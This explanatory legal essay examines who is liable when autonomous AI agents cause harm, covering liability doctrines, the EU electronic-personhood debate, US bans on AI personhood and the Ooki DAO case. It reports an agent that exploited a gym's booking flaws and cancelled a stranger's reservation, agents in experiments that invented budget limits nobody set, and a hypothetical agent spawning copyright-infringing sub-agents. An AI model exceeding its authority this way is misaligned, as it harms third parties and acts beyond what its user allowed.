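# Can an AI agent be held liable? Criminal and civil responsibility for what autonomous AI systems do

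## What the law requires before anyone is liable

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little human supervision. When an AI agent causes harm, someone may want compensation or punishment, so lawyers ask who is liable, meaning legally responsible for the harm. Most of the rules they use are older than computers and assume that harm comes either from a person who made a choice or from a tool that such a person was using. An AI agent fits neither description well. A small Australian case from August 2026 shows how each rule works and where it is hard to apply to AI agents.

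### The fitness-class incident

An Australian man, whom the press identified only as Andrew, used the assistant OpenClaw to book fitness classes. The programmer Willison (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source tool that runs on the user's own device. Andrew's copy used Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

According to Android Authority, the agent first found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It then cancelled the first person's place on the list, which moved Andrew to third, and told him so. Andrew asked it to put the other person back, but it could not.

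The accounts differ on details that matter. In The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, Andrew told the agent to move him up, an instruction rather than a question. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the stranger lost a place in the class itself, while the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, reports only the loss of a place on the waiting list. The story goes back to one report by ABC News, so it is best read as allegation.

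Lawyers in such a case would distinguish between the developer (the maker of the model, here Anthropic), the deployer (the business that uses the model in a product or service) and the user (the person who gives it a task). This case has almost no separate deployer. OpenClaw is published as code that anyone can run, and Andrew ran it himself, so he was the user and also did much of what a deployer does.

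### Civil and criminal liability

In a civil case, the injured person sues, and if the claim succeeds, the court usually orders the defendant to pay compensation. Compensation is meant to shift the loss to whoever ought to bear it and to give people a financial reason to take precautions. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and a conviction carries public blame and possibly prison. Prosecutors must therefore prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

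The same event can lead to both civil and criminal liability. The displaced gym-goer has lost almost nothing that a court could value in money. A prosecutor would be more interested in the cancellation itself, since many countries make it a crime to alter data on someone else's computer without permission.

### Who can be a defendant

A criminal or civil case needs a defendant, which generally has to be a legal person. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights or duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. No legal system currently treats an AI system as a person that can be sued or charged. For England and Wales, the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) attributes many of the legal problems with AI partly to this lack of legal personality. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies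 to new technology, also starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, and adds that people and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to AI. On American law, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) classes AI as property and compares it with animals. The victim of a dog bite, for example, sues the owner. The AI agent that cancelled the booking is therefore not liable under any of the rules below.

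That could change by degrees, because legislators can grant some of the rights and duties of personhood without granting them all. A company can own property, make contracts and sue, but it cannot vote or marry. A small child can own a house, but no prosecutor can charge her with a crime. Roman law separated these rights and duties further. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give a slave a fund to manage, the *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang recount that creditors could then sue the master for the slave's debts up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal.

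A legislature could likewise let claimants sue an AI system and give it no other legal standing. It would then have to give the system a way to pay damages. A defendant with too few assets to pay damages is judgment-proof, and if victims could sue only a judgment-proof AI system, the people who built and ran it would have little financial reason to make it safer. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the Commission as saying that there would also have to be some mechanism for sanctioning an AI system that committed an offence.

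### Acts and guilty minds

A crime normally requires a forbidden act together with a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, an American template that many US states have drawn on, ranks mens rea in four levels. It has no force in Australia, but it is a convenient ladder to hold against Andrew's case:

- Purpose: the forbidden result is what the person is aiming at. Andrew tells the agent to throw somebody off the list.
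- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. Andrew learns that the agent can move him up only by cancelling a stranger's place, and lets it go ahead.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Andrew suspects that the agent may tamper with other people's bookings and asks anyway.
- Negligence: the person fails to notice a risk of that kind, and the failure is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

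On the reported facts, purpose and knowledge would probably be too hard to prove, since Andrew seems to have learned about the cancellation afterwards and then tried to reverse it. Recklessness would be easier to prove. By the time he asked about the waiting list, the agent had already found a way round the limit on advance bookings. If Andrew knew that, he knew the agent exploited flaws it found. He also works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, so it would be harder for him to claim he didn't know how agents behave. But a prosecutor would have to show that he was aware of the risk that the agent would delete a stranger's reservation, not just the risk that it would book too early. Many computer-crime statutes require intent or knowledge, so recklessness would not be enough under them.

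The law also requires an act, and Andrew cancelled nothing himself. Courts have long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. Suppose Andrew had asked a friend to cancel the top reservation, and the friend mistakenly believed it was Andrew's own. The friend would be an innocent agent, someone who carries out a crime without the guilty mind (mens rea), and the prosecutor would charge Andrew. If software did the cancelling instead, a court might not need the doctrine and could simply call the program a tool. Either way, the court would attribute only the act to the person behind it, and the prosecutor must still prove that person's own mens rea. The doctrine would therefore apply to a user who sent an AI agent to break in, but probably not to Andrew.

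In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay suggest that prosecutors judge whether a developer was reckless by asking what it knew when it decided to release the system. They offer two experiments as evidence of what a developer could know. In fifty trials, they told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, while the test environment produced missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it almost never just repeated a failed command; it looked for another way. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay argue that anyone who releases such systems into finance or healthcare will find it harder to claim surprise.

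The web-server trials are weaker evidence than they look, because the obstacles were technical faults and an agent that works around a missing file might not disregard a stranger's rights. The invented budget ceilings are more relevant. Even so, a general assistant that books gym classes is very different from the high-risk uses that Gervais and Nay have in mind, and a prosecution of Anthropic on these facts seems very unlikely.

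### Routes to compensation

Civil claimants have more to work with, because most civil rules do not ask for a guilty mind.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a kind of harm the courts compensate. A claimant suing Andrew could cite the Australian Signals Directorate's advice that individuals keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a human approve their actions, particularly where other users may be affected. But the Directorate published that advice the day after the story broke, so it would be weaker evidence against him than against later users. A claimant suing Anthropic would have to find fault with how the company tested, released or monitored the model. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that this is a demanding standard while norms of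 reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. Anat Lior, another academic lawyer, is more hopeful for claimants, arguing that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. The gym may also have been negligent, because it left its cancellation system open to anyone.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Courts have traditionally kept it for things like wild animals and explosives. If Australia had applied it to AI agents, the displaced gym-goer would need to prove only that the agent caused a loss, and the remaining dispute would be over which of the people behind the agent has to pay.

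These two rules give developers different incentives. Under negligence, a developer that meets the accepted standard of testing pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has reason to meet the standard and keep records. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it also has reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet and to hold back a product whose accidents cost more than it earns. That can keep useful products off the market, and Calo expects courts to refuse strict liability for AI makers for roughly this reason, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Users also have less reason to watch the agent if they know that the developer will always pay.

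Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. In the American formulation that Gervais and Nay cite, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Here, the agent could have been designed to stop for approval before changing anybody else's booking. Developers facing such claims have reason to build that step in, even though users may find it tiresome. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service rather than a product, but American courts have begun to abandon that position. In the EU, Axios notes, a directive will make it easier to get compensation for defective commercial AI software from December 2026. Even so, a product liability claim over OpenClaw would be hard to bring, because these rules are mostly aimed at commercial sellers and chiefly cover injury or property damage,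 not a lost place on a waiting list.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is liable for an employee's. An employee is one kind of legal agent, someone the law treats as acting for another, called the principal. If the doctrine applied in the gym case, Andrew would be liable for what the AI agent did in carrying out his request. A strict lawyer would object that the AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so there is no wrong for Andrew to answer for. Gervais and Nay think courts can still extend the doctrine, and they point out that an agent's autonomy does not excuse the principal. A principal who hands over more discretion carries more of the risk. It would also matter whether Andrew gave an order or asked a question, because a claimant would have to argue that even the question authorised the AI agent to act. If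 courts took this route, users would have reason to write narrow instructions, and businesses that deploy AI agents would have reason to limit what those agents can access.

### Status and attribution

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, said of the gym case that "only a legal person can be liable at law", and The Next Web called the result something of a legal vacuum. Delaney is correct, but even if an AI system is not a legal person, its conduct may still count, for some legal purpose, as the conduct of someone who is. Gervais and Nay separate this question of attribution from the question of the system's own legal status, which such discussions tend to confuse with it.

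A person can be bound by a contract that a program made, even though the program has no more legal status than a vending machine. US statutes on electronic commerce recognise contracts that programs make without a human watching, and the decision to use the program counts as the necessary intent. If Andrew had lived under such a statute and set the agent up to buy classes, and it had bought him a ten-class pass, he would probably owe the money. No rule this settled covers the cancelled reservation, where the difficulty is attributing the agent's act to someone.

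### The responsibility gap

Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission warns of "liability gaps", where no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) presents an older and more general form of this idea. It starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.

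Matthias says that an ordinary machine's operating manual divides control between the manufacturer and the user. If I burn my house down with a normal candle, I am at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes. Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great cost. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would learn. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a child. Matthias argues that if nobody had enough control, nobody can justly be held responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He did not think giving up such machines was realistic.

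The gym case fits this only in part. Matthias's machines rewrite their own rules while in use, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model's behaviour is surprising because it can do so much with a short request. The result is still similar, because nobody chose to cancel that reservation. Mukherjee and Chang describe a worse case, in which a user asks for a report on market trends and the agent launches more agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for something lawful and the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, so each has a defence, and no court will hear a claim against the software.

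Matthias's case has a weak step as a legal argument. In a footnote, he dismisses statistical prediction because knowing how 97% of elevators perform is no guarantee against error, but negligence law has never required a guarantee. A carmaker that knows too many of its brakes will fail may be liable even if it cannot say which ones. What happened at the gym was specification gaming, in which an agent meets its objective through a loophole that its user did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance had already identified this problem, so a court could well call it a foreseeable kind of harm even though nobody foresaw this instance. Strict liability does not depend on anyone's control. Some philosophers even think the problem is too many responsible people, the opposite of a gap, and the list of candidates in the gym case gives their view some support.

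Gervais and Nay raise a different objection, that the law already attributes intent to actors without minds. Their example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm although he said he had signed as a joke. The court judged his intent by how his conduct looked to the buyer. Courts also convict companies by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended. On this view, intent is a way of allocating responsibility, and a court can use it without deciding whether a machine thinks.

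For contracts and compensation this seems right. It applies less fully to crime, because a court that convicts a company attributes to it the guilty mind of some human, or at least combines the mental states of several. In the gym case there may be no such mental state to attribute. Gervais and Nay partly concede this. They reject the idea of a guilty machine and rely on the recklessness of the people who release it. If those people were not even reckless, nobody is guilty, which is also how criminal law treats most accidents. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, instead proposed five criteria for giving machines a purely legal responsibility of their own, which would close the gap by changing their status.

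## The European proposal for "electronic persons" and the laws that forbid AI personhood

Eight years after Matthias proposed giving machines a legal responsibility of their own, the European Parliament took up a version of the idea. Its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asked the European Commission to draft a law on civil liability for robots and listed personhood as one of several options. The Commission was free to decline. The personhood option still became the best-known proposal to make a machine pay for the harm it causes. The EU had given up the idea by 2020, and a few American states have passed laws against it.

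### What the Parliament asked for

The Parliament observed that a robot becomes less like a simple tool as it becomes more autonomous. It accepted that the existing rules work when the victim can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. But if a robot learns from its own experience, there might be no such person, and the victim would not know whom to sue. The Parliament was more concerned with compensating the victim than with fairness to the person blamed, which had worried Matthias.

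Paragraph 59 listed six options for the Commission to study, five of which need no new kind of person. Suppose a warehouse robot starts a fire that spreads to the building next door. Under those five options, the robot's producer or owner would have had to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a compensation fund would pay if no policy covered the fire. The neighbour could look up the robot's registration number in an EU register to find out who had paid into the fund and what limit applied to property damage. A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed to the fund might get limited liability. The Parliament left open whether all robots would share one fund or each category would have its own, and whether contributors would pay once or at intervals.

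Paragraph 59(f) went further, suggesting that in the long run at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The neighbour could then sue the robot, and the money would presumably come from its fund. The European Parliament did not say whether the neighbour could still sue the manufacturer as well, and much of the later disagreement depends on the answer. For the present, however, paragraph 56 says that "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", and the annex on what the new law should contain includes the register, the insurance and the fund but leaves out electronic persons.

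Most of today's AI agents would not have qualified as electronic persons. The Parliament wanted the definition of a smart robot to require autonomy, an ability to adapt and "at least a minor physical support". Andrew's booking agent was only software, so it would probably have fallen outside the definition, unless a court counted his computer as physical support.

### The open letter and the EU's retreat

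Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, organised the opposition. Her open letter to the Commission dates from March 2018 (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics were behind it, while UP' Magazine put the number of signatories at 220. The signatories called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted people's idea of robots. They had some grounds for this, since the resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem, and Saudi Arabia had announced in October 2017 that it was making a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, considers that announcement a likely publicity stunt.

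The signatories' legal argument was that no existing kind of person is a suitable model for a robot. They said that giving a robot the legal status of a human being could breach human rights law, and that a company is also an unsuitable model because people represent and direct it.

The worry about human rights seems misplaced, since the Parliament proposed only a duty to pay, and companies have such duties without a right to dignity. The point about companies is harder to answer. Even the Whanganui River in New Zealand, a legal person, has human guardians who act for it. Unlike a river, an AI agent could write its own court papers, but people would still have to put money into its fund and decide how much.

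The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and its AI strategy of April 2018 left the idea out. In 2019 the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that the law could attribute harm by autonomous systems to existing people and companies. The group added that an electronic person would need its own assets, and that its liability would in effect be limited to their value.

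In October 2020, the Parliament itself said in a new resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked instead that operators of high-risk systems be strictly liable and required to carry insurance. The EU has not enacted that plan either, though it has revised its rules on defective products.

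### Arguments for an AI defendant

The academic debate is much older than the resolution. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. At first, a human trustee might use a program for investment advice. Later the trustee might follow the advice routinely, until people setting up trusts saw little reason to pay a human who added little and might steal. A program that lost the money would have no assets of its own to repay it, but Solum argued that it could carry insurance. He did not think the programs of 1992 were capable of serving as trustees.

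The argument for personhood in accident cases is that victims need one defendant with money. In the gym case, a claimant has to choose among Andrew, Anthropic, the gym and the programmers who published OpenClaw, each of whom can blame the others. If the agent were a legal person with a fund, the claimant would sue it, prove that it caused the loss and leave the insurers to argue over who should bear the cost.

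Maritime law already works a little like this. In the United States, if a ship rams a boat, the boat's owner can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell the ship to pay the judgment. But unlike a ship, a running copy of an AI agent has no resale value, and the model behind it belongs to the developer, so a claimant could collect only from money that somebody had set aside.

Some people also think AI systems may come to have experiences, and that the law should then protect their interests. Liebman separates this moral case for personhood, which concerns an AI's rights, from the practical case, which concerns its duties. The two overlap, because a system that has to pay damages would probably need a right to own property. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the odds of AI systems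 having inner experiences of some kind within ten years at 25 to 30 percent.

Solum thought there would be good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved like one and cognitive science found that the behaviour came from processes similar to those of the human mind. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reply in *The Rights Monster* that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They argue that this problem gets worse as AI systems work in swarms. None of this settles who should pay for a warehouse fire, because the law lets people sue companies even though companies feel nothing.

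### Empty funds and liability shields

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the people*, agreed that a legislature could make a robot a legal person but argued that it should not. They feared that victims would have no way to hold an electronic person to account for violating their rights, and that people would shift legal risk onto robots while keeping the benefits for themselves.

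One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that bought tin to keep the price up. It ran out of money in 1985, owing creditors hundreds of millions of pounds. The English courts treated it as a legal person separate from its members, so the creditors could not make the governments pay.

Making the robot the only defendant can weaken the manufacturer's incentive to make it safe. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 2% chance of causing the fire, which would do €10 million of damage, and a €100,000 safety feature would prevent it. A manufacturer that must pay for all the damage saves €200,000 on average by fitting the feature, so it has reason to fit it. If the robot is the only defendant and its fund holds €1 million, which the manufacturer must refill after a fire, the feature saves the manufacturer only €20,000 on average, less than it costs. If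 the fire happens, the neighbour bears the other €9 million.

The European Parliament had seen part of this problem. It mentioned liability limits only for property damage, and it did not want victims of other harm to get less because a robot had caused it. But even victims entitled to full damages would recover little from a defendant whose fund is empty.

If the manufacturer stayed liable alongside the robot, the robot's legal personhood would not shield the manufacturer. Victims would lose nothing, and the manufacturer would still have reason to fit the safety feature. But Pope Leo XIV's warning to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, might still apply (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). Juries and journalists could get used to blaming the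 robot even if the manufacturer was also in court.

It's also unclear what the electronic person would be. An inspector can attach a number to a robot's body, but Andrew's copy of OpenClaw relied on a model that many other people were using at the same time. The person could be the model, that copy of OpenClaw, or the single session that cancelled the booking. Anthropic would presumably provide the fund for the model, which would make the arrangement hard to distinguish from ordinary developer liability. Sessions may last only minutes, and nobody is going to set up a fund for each one.

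### Insurance without personhood

Compulsory insurance and compensation funds do not require legal personhood. Car owners must insure their cars, even though a car is not a legal person. EU law lets crash victims claim directly from the insurer, and national funds pay when the driver is uninsured or unknown.

The UK has extended this arrangement to self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, which may be the manufacturer. This gives the victim one defendant with money. Insurers might refuse to cover AI agents because agents have no long accident record, but making an agent an electronic person would not solve this problem, since it would need the same insurance.

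Limited liability does not require personhood either, since the European Parliament listed it as a separate option for those who pay into a fund. The strongest remaining argument for personhood is probably that an AI agent might keep acting after its owner has died or disappeared. A fund in the agent's own name could then pay its victims, if someone had put money in it, but a general fund like those for hit-and-run accidents would work just as well. Personhood would be more useful for contracts, because an agent that owned money could buy and sell on its own account, but this would not help accident victims.

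The Law Commission nevertheless reopened the question in July 2025 with a discussion paper that raised legal personality for AI systems as a possible answer to liability gaps. The paper made no recommendations and left open which systems should have legal personality and which rights and duties should come with it.

Legislators could also require a company to answer for what each AI agent does. The Commission and the Scottish Law Commission recommended this approach for self-driving cars in 2022, and the UK Parliament adopted it in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The authorities therefore know which company is responsible for how a car drives before any crash happens. However, an open-source AI agent like OpenClaw might have no company willing to take on that role.

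### American laws against AI personhood

The first American bans had little to do with AI. The sponsor of Idaho's 2022 ban, Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about rights for farm animals, trees and rivers. When a colleague asked whether such claims were causing problems in Idaho, she called the bill "proactive". Her first draft denied personhood to all animals and inanimate objects. According to Liebman, she soon replaced it with a version that exempted humans and corporations.

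The Idaho law, which is still in the 2026 code, denies personhood to AI, inanimate objects, all animals except humans, and "environmental elements". Companies keep their legal personhood, so an AI system that ran a company would still be acting through a legal person.

Utah followed in 2024. Governmental entities there, including courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence or ten other categories, such as weather and astronomical objects. Because Utah defines legal personhood as rights and obligations, the law seems to rule out giving an AI duties without rights, and a judge could hardly order an AI agent to pay damages. The law constrains the legislature less, since the legislature can repeal it at any time. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, challenged the ban. A trial court dismissed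 the suit in May 2025, ruling that it could not decide the case, though The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June 2026.

North Dakota's legislature removed a ban on AI personhood from its 2023 bill and enacted only a general definition of "person", as Liebman points out. The Regulatory Review nonetheless counts the state among those with a ban.

Tennessee's law is the most recent. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists among the sponsors' reasons that companies had appointed robots as chief executives and that chatbots had appeared on ballots. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate reduced the bill to one clarification, that "person" in the Tennessee Code "does not include artificial intelligence", algorithms, software, hardware or machines. The original bill also covered the terms "life" and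 "natural person".

The definition's effective date is 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick. It is narrower than Utah's ban because it only defines a word in the state's statutes. Many statutes forbid "a person" to do something, so the definition could mean that an AI agent cannot break them, and it does not help a court decide who has broken them instead.

Other states have not got as far. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. In June, The Regulatory Review listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending, but the Missouri and Washington legislatures had already finished their regular sessions, so any bill they had not passed would have to be reintroduced.

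In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported in September that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. Camuel is a Democrat, but Democrats in Idaho and Utah had voted 34 to 3 against bans on AI personhood, while Republicans had voted 162 to 5 for them.

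In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost objects that these laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no scientific review. "Permanently" is too strong, because the next legislature can repeal them. Still, Oklahoma could have easily adopted Rost's remedy, which is to have the ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it. Rost also suggests a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

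The sponsors' most practical reason for banning AI personhood is that companies might blame their software. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, wanted to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. A ban does little to prevent this. A company can still deny fault by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, and that defence works just as well if the agent is property. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee leave the defence unchanged, along with the ordinary rules on negligence, product liability and vicarious liability. A company can also move its AI business into a subsidiary that every state recognises as a legal person but that has too few assets to pay a judgment.

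### The Ohio bill

Under Ohio's proposed House Bill 469, an AI system could not marry, own property or serve as a company director, and "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void" (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*). Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The owner or user who directed or employed the system would be responsible for any harm it caused, even through misuse. Developers and manufacturers would be responsible for defects and negligence, and calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse anyone.

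If Ohio law had applied to the gym case, Andrew would apparently have been responsible for the lost place no matter how careful he had been, while anyone suing Anthropic would have had to prove a defect or negligence. Such a law would give users and deployers strong reason to supervise their agents or keep them away from risky tasks, but would give developers less reason to take precautions beyond the accepted standard.

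The bill's definition of "owner" makes this less certain, because it includes any company that "creates" an AI system. A claimant could argue that Anthropic is also an owner, and if a court agreed, the separate rule for developers would give them very little protection. It is also unclear how an owner and a separate user would share the loss.

The bill would also let a claimant hold a parent company liable by proving that it had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, or had used the corporate structure to deflect liability. This addresses the liability shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared, in its existing corporate form, though a deliberate scheme may be hard to prove.

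The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, when the technology industry group TechNet testified against the bill. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session closes at the end of 2026.

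## Companies and DAOs as models for AI: the Ooki DAO case

Companies are the standard example of a legal person without a mind, and the American bans on AI personhood don't affect them. Courts have convicted companies of crimes for more than a century. In 2023, a federal judge ruled against Ooki DAO, an organisation that ran on software and token votes. Both examples show that a defendant can be liable without having a mind. They are less useful as precedents for suing an AI agent, because in both cases the court could find people behind the defendant.

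### How a company commits a crime

In the early 1900s, managers at the New York Central railroad secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers, which was a federal crime. A jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, and the judge fined the railroad $108,000 and Pomeroy $6,000. The railroad objected that its fine would fall on innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld its conviction in *New York Central v. United States* (1909). Companies handled most of the country's business by then, and the court thought Congress could not control them if it could punish only their employees.

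Federal courts have since made this a general method. The prosecutor proves that an employee committed the forbidden act with the mental state the crime requires, while doing their job and intending, at least partly, to benefit the company. The court then attributes both the act and the intent to the company, and can do so even if the employee was junior and had disobeyed company policy. Mukherjee and Chang note a lasting dispute over whether fines can adequately punish or deter something that can't be imprisoned.

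Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. American banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and a customer of the Bank of New England avoided a report 31 times by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the bank's employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. An appeals court approved this instruction in 1987, because large companies divide knowledge among their staff. But only knowledge could be added up this way, and the jury still had to find that the bank had wilfully failed to report. Jurors could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to the rules.

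English courts traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the people who direct a company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised cheap washing powder, run out of the reduced packets and charged a customer full price, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords quashed Tesco's conviction, holding that a shop manager was not the company's "directing mind". This favoured big companies, whose directors seldom know what happens in a shop. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023, so that a senior manager's guilt is enough to convict the company, and in 2025 the government proposed extending the change to all crimes.

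Suppose a railroad now lets an AI agent set its freight prices, and the agent starts paying secret refunds because they win customers. Nobody at the railroad decided to pay them, so a court has no Pomeroy whose intent it could attribute to the company. If an accountant has noticed the refunds and a lawyer knows that refunds are illegal, an American prosecutor could argue that the company knew both things, while an English prosecutor would need a guilty senior manager. The American rule gives companies a reason to pass warnings about their AI agents to someone who can act on them. It might also tempt them not to look, although courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

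### Suing Ooki DAO

The Ooki case began with bZeroX, an ordinary limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts. From 2019, bZeroX ran software that let people bet on the prices of virtual currencies with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, controlled the software through "administrator keys", which let them change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. The company never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, and did not check who its customers were.

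In August 2021, bZeroX transferred control of its platform to a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation. Members of a DAO use digital tokens to vote on how to manage shared software and money. The DAO kept the platform running as before and later renamed itself Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC (2022), the founders had told their community that the change would make the business "enforcement-proof". In September 2022, the regulator settled with bZeroX and the founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO on the same day.

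A lawsuit cannot proceed until the claimant delivers the court papers to the defendant, which is called service. Ooki DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC put the papers in the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its discussion forum, where someone soon posted a message acknowledging the lawsuit and discussing what to do next. Four outside groups, including the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, told the court that this was not proper service. They also argued that nobody could sue the DAO because it was a technology, and that suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable.

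Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He found that the CFTC was suing the token holders' organisation, which controlled the keys, rather than the code. In California, an unincorporated association is two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. They must also use a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires the court to recognise the group. Orrick found that token holders were persons, and he inferred their consent because those who didn't want a say in running the DAO could sell their tokens. Their common purpose was governing the DAO, which seemed to cover even holders who never voted. He found that fairness required recognising the group because the platform was allegedly operating illegally and "someone must be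 responsible".

Orrick had also required the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023), Orrick had not yet decided whether the DAO was liable under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces.

In June 2023, Judge William Orrick decided that Ooki DAO was a person under the Commodity Exchange Act. The Act punishes "any person" who breaks certain rules and defines the word to include associations, and Ooki DAO was an association. The ruling did not make it a legal person for every other purpose. Because nobody had appeared for the DAO, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) takes the CFTC's factual allegations as true. Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations: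 illegal trading, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to run the required customer and money-laundering checks. He also ordered the DAO's website taken down, since this might be the only way to make his ban on further violations effective.

The decision is a weaker precedent than the CFTC (2023) suggested when it called it precedent-setting, because no defendant contested the case. The outside groups did, however, argue at length about what counts as an association.

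### Who pays for a DAO

The obvious source of money for the penalty was the DAO's treasury, which held the fees its users had paid, but virtual currency is hard to seize without help from whoever controls the keys. In its settlement, the CFTC had already held Bean and Kistner personally liable for the DAO's violations because they were active members. The same reasoning could apply to anyone who had voted with Ooki tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that her colleagues were relying on two contract disputes and one tort case, all between private parties under state law, to impose penalties that only the government can impose.

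Private claimants have tried a similar route. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens in another DAO, Lido, sold them at a loss and sued under federal securities law. Lido pools its users' virtual currency, puts it up as the deposit needed to earn rewards for verifying transactions, and keeps 5% of the rewards. The company Dolphin argued on Lido's behalf that it was just autonomous software. In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California replied that, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, which software does not do by itself.

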